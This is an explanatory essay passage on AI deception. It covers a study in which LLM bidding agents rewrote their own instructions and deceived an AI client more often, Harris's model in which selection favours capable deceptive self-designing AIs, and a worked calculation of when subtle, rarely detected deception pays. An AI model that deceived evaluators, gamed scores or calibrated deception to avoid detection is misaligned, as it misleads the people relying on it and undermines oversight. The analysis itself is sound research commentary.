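Researchers have also looked for signs of planning in AI agents, which are AI models that act to complete a task. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and limits. Another AI model played the client, who saw only the bids and the discussion. The same model also served as an auditor, with access to the private profiles, and recorded which claims were deceptive.

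After a session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution, but each agent made only one revision and its weights stayed the same. The table gives the results for agents whose instructions didn't mention deception and whose revisions could go in any direction.

| AI model | Contracts won, before and after revision | Turns with deceptive content, before and after |
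|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |

The agents also described their deception as a choice. In their reflections, Gemini decided to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. When asked to assess their own conduct, they acknowledged every deception the auditor had found. They seemed to know which statements were false, so these were not ordinary hallucinations.

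If these descriptions are accurate, each agent reflected on its results and wrote itself better instructions, as a banker might after losing a sale. This was nothing like the blind evolution of an orchid, since no population of honest and deceptive agents competed to leave copies. Even before they revised their instructions, the agents had said something false in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions.

It is less certain that the agents planned as people do. They learned from text in which people explain their strategies, so "I will exaggerate our experience" may be an imitation of how bidders talk. Agents that had been encouraged to deceive developed a strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine new ones, where Gemini and Qwen won every contract. This could reflect flexible planning, but the strategy was a set of written instructions that may simply have been general enough to work elsewhere.

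It is unclear whether deception won the contracts. When Ying and colleagues guided Gemini towards honesty, it also won every contract in the main experiment, although only about 40 per cent of its turns contained deceptive content. But it made more separate false claims per session than agents without such guidance, so its bids were hardly honest. The client was also an AI model, so the results may not apply to people.

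An ability to plan would make deception more likely than it is in nature. A planner can mislead people in situations that selection never prepared it for, and can change its method in response to a new check. It can also respond to a request to stop. When guided towards honesty, Qwen decided to stop deceiving about 90 per cent of the time, and Kimi about 60 per cent. In this respect, the agents were more like bank employees than orchids.

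### What an AI model has at stake

An employee who games a sales target usually understands the rules and wants the bonus. An AI model can learn facts about its own training from what it has read, or from instructions that describe a test, but it is harder to find anything that corresponds to wanting the bonus. A score is a number that an algorithm uses to change the model's weights, not a payment that the model can keep or spend. The algorithm can make these changes whether or not the model represents the score or cares about it.

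Boudry argues that real deception must serve an interest. A moth doesn't know that its wings mislead birds, but fooling them serves the interests of its genes by helping them spread. He says that once an AI model is in use, its future doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user. He concludes that language models only appear to deceive, just as they only appear to fall in love.

A trait can have a misleading function because of how it arose, even if selection no longer acts on it. The pattern on a moth's wings still has the function of deceiving birds after the moth has laid its last eggs, because the pattern exists as a result of fooling birds in the past. In the same way, an AI model's habit of inventing evidence can have a misleading function if training strengthened it because raters believed the evidence, even if the model's weights never change again. In practice they may change,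 since developers often use people's reactions to one version to train the next.

Boudry's point is stronger against the idea that an AI model has lasting aims of its own. He contrasts the deep, persistent drives of evolved animals with the narrow goals of software, such as winning the current game of chess. An AI model without lasting aims has less reason than an employee to plan a deception that won't benefit it until next year. Agents that work for longer periods may develop more stable goals, but long tasks don't by themselves give an agent a wish to survive or gain power.

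Employees may stay honest because they fear dismissal or would feel ashamed. An AI model with no personal interests lacks these restraints, so its honesty has to come from its training and instructions. Having no such interests makes long-term, self-interested deception less likely than in a firm, but does little to prevent misleading habits that earn high scores in training.

### Harris's model of capability and deception

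Some of these differences could become more important if AI systems design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, modelled a process in which AI programs propose new programs and people decide how much computing power each one gets. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of a successor n in the next generation is

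y_n(t + 1) = Σ Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. Q_nm is the probability that m designs n, and f_m is m's fitness, meaning the computing power that people give to its successors. The model has people control fitness while the programs themselves determine what their successors are like. Successors can differ greatly from their parents, and no earlier design ever returns.

Fitness doesn't necessarily rise under these rules. If every program can design only a slightly worse successor, the population will get worse whatever people prefer. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only further copies of itself, so a good design can never disappear. Harris proved that under these conditions average fitness approaches the highest level that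 any reachable program attains or comes close to.

To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

f = C + D

C is the fitness a program gains by being useful, and D is the fitness it gains by deceiving evaluators. Suppose C can be at most 10 and D at most 4. A fully capable and honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable but fully deceptive one has 14. If both exist as locked copies, the deceptive line grows 1.4 times as fast each generation. Starting from equal numbers, it outnumbers the honest one by more than 800 to 1 after 20 generations. Harris proved that in this version of the model, average capability and average deception both approach their maximum.

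The result depends on capability (C) and deception (D) being independent. It assumes that programs can combine any reachable level of one with any reachable level of the other, and that deceptive programs are neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Suppose instead that the two compete for resources, so that C² + D² can't exceed 100. An honest program can still reach a fitness (C + D) of 10, but the fittest program has a C and a D of about 7.1 each, for a fitness of about 14.1. Selection would then favour a program with nearly 30 per cent less capability than the most capable honest program.

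Fitness also has to be a simple sum, so that deception adds the same amount however capable a program is. Without the locked copies, programs could lose a successful combination before it spread. Harris acknowledges that the model is highly simplified. The programs don't communicate or adjust their designs to what people do, and people don't change how they evaluate programs after discovering a deception.

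### When detected deception is costly

Harris's D is the gain that remains after any costs, so a small penalty could simply lower its maximum. A more realistic penalty would break the assumption that fitness is a sum. Suppose developers delete any program they catch deceiving them, and that they catch it with probability q. Its expected fitness is then

f = (1 − q) × (C + D)

An honest program keeps C, so deception increases expected fitness only if q is less than D / (C + D). The table uses invented figures to show the expected fitness of three strategies when usefulness is worth 10 and when it is worth 100.

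| Strategy | Gain from deception | Chance of detection | Fitness if C = 10 | Fitness if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Crude deception | 4 | 50% | 7 | 52 |
| Subtle deception | 2 | 5% | 11.4 | 96.9 |

Selection favours subtle deception over both honesty and crude deception when usefulness is worth 10, but honesty does best when usefulness is worth 100, because a program that deceives then risks much more for the same gain. Developers can therefore discourage deception without catching every case. They can catch more of it, make it less profitable, or reward usefulness enough that deception isn't worth the risk. But their estimate of q may be badly wrong, since they can't count the deceptions they miss.

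### Replacing human judgment with objective scores

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as how well a program performs a well-defined computing task. If no human opinion affects which programs multiply, selection can't favour a program for fooling human evaluators. Harris concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the scoring.

This advice is good for tasks with reliable checks. If an AI model writes a mathematical proof, a proof-checking program can verify every step, regardless of how persuasive the accompanying explanation is. People still have to check that the theorem they asked for is the one they wanted.

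Many tasks have no such check. An AI model that gives medical or legal advice needs to be clear and to notice what the user has misunderstood, and usually a person has to judge whether it does. If developers score only what they can measure objectively, the rest may be neglected, as happens when an employer pays for only one part of a job. Some objective tests also encourage language models to guess.

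An automatic test can also be a receiver. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to fool a test that involved no human judgment. Objective scoring removes the reward for deceiving human raters, but exploiting the scoring software's mistakes can raise scores just as much, and people who trust the results will be misled too. Developers could reduce this risk by using a different test, kept out of training and selection, to check whether high scores reflect real ability. If they also chose AI models by their results on that test, it would be open to the same problem.
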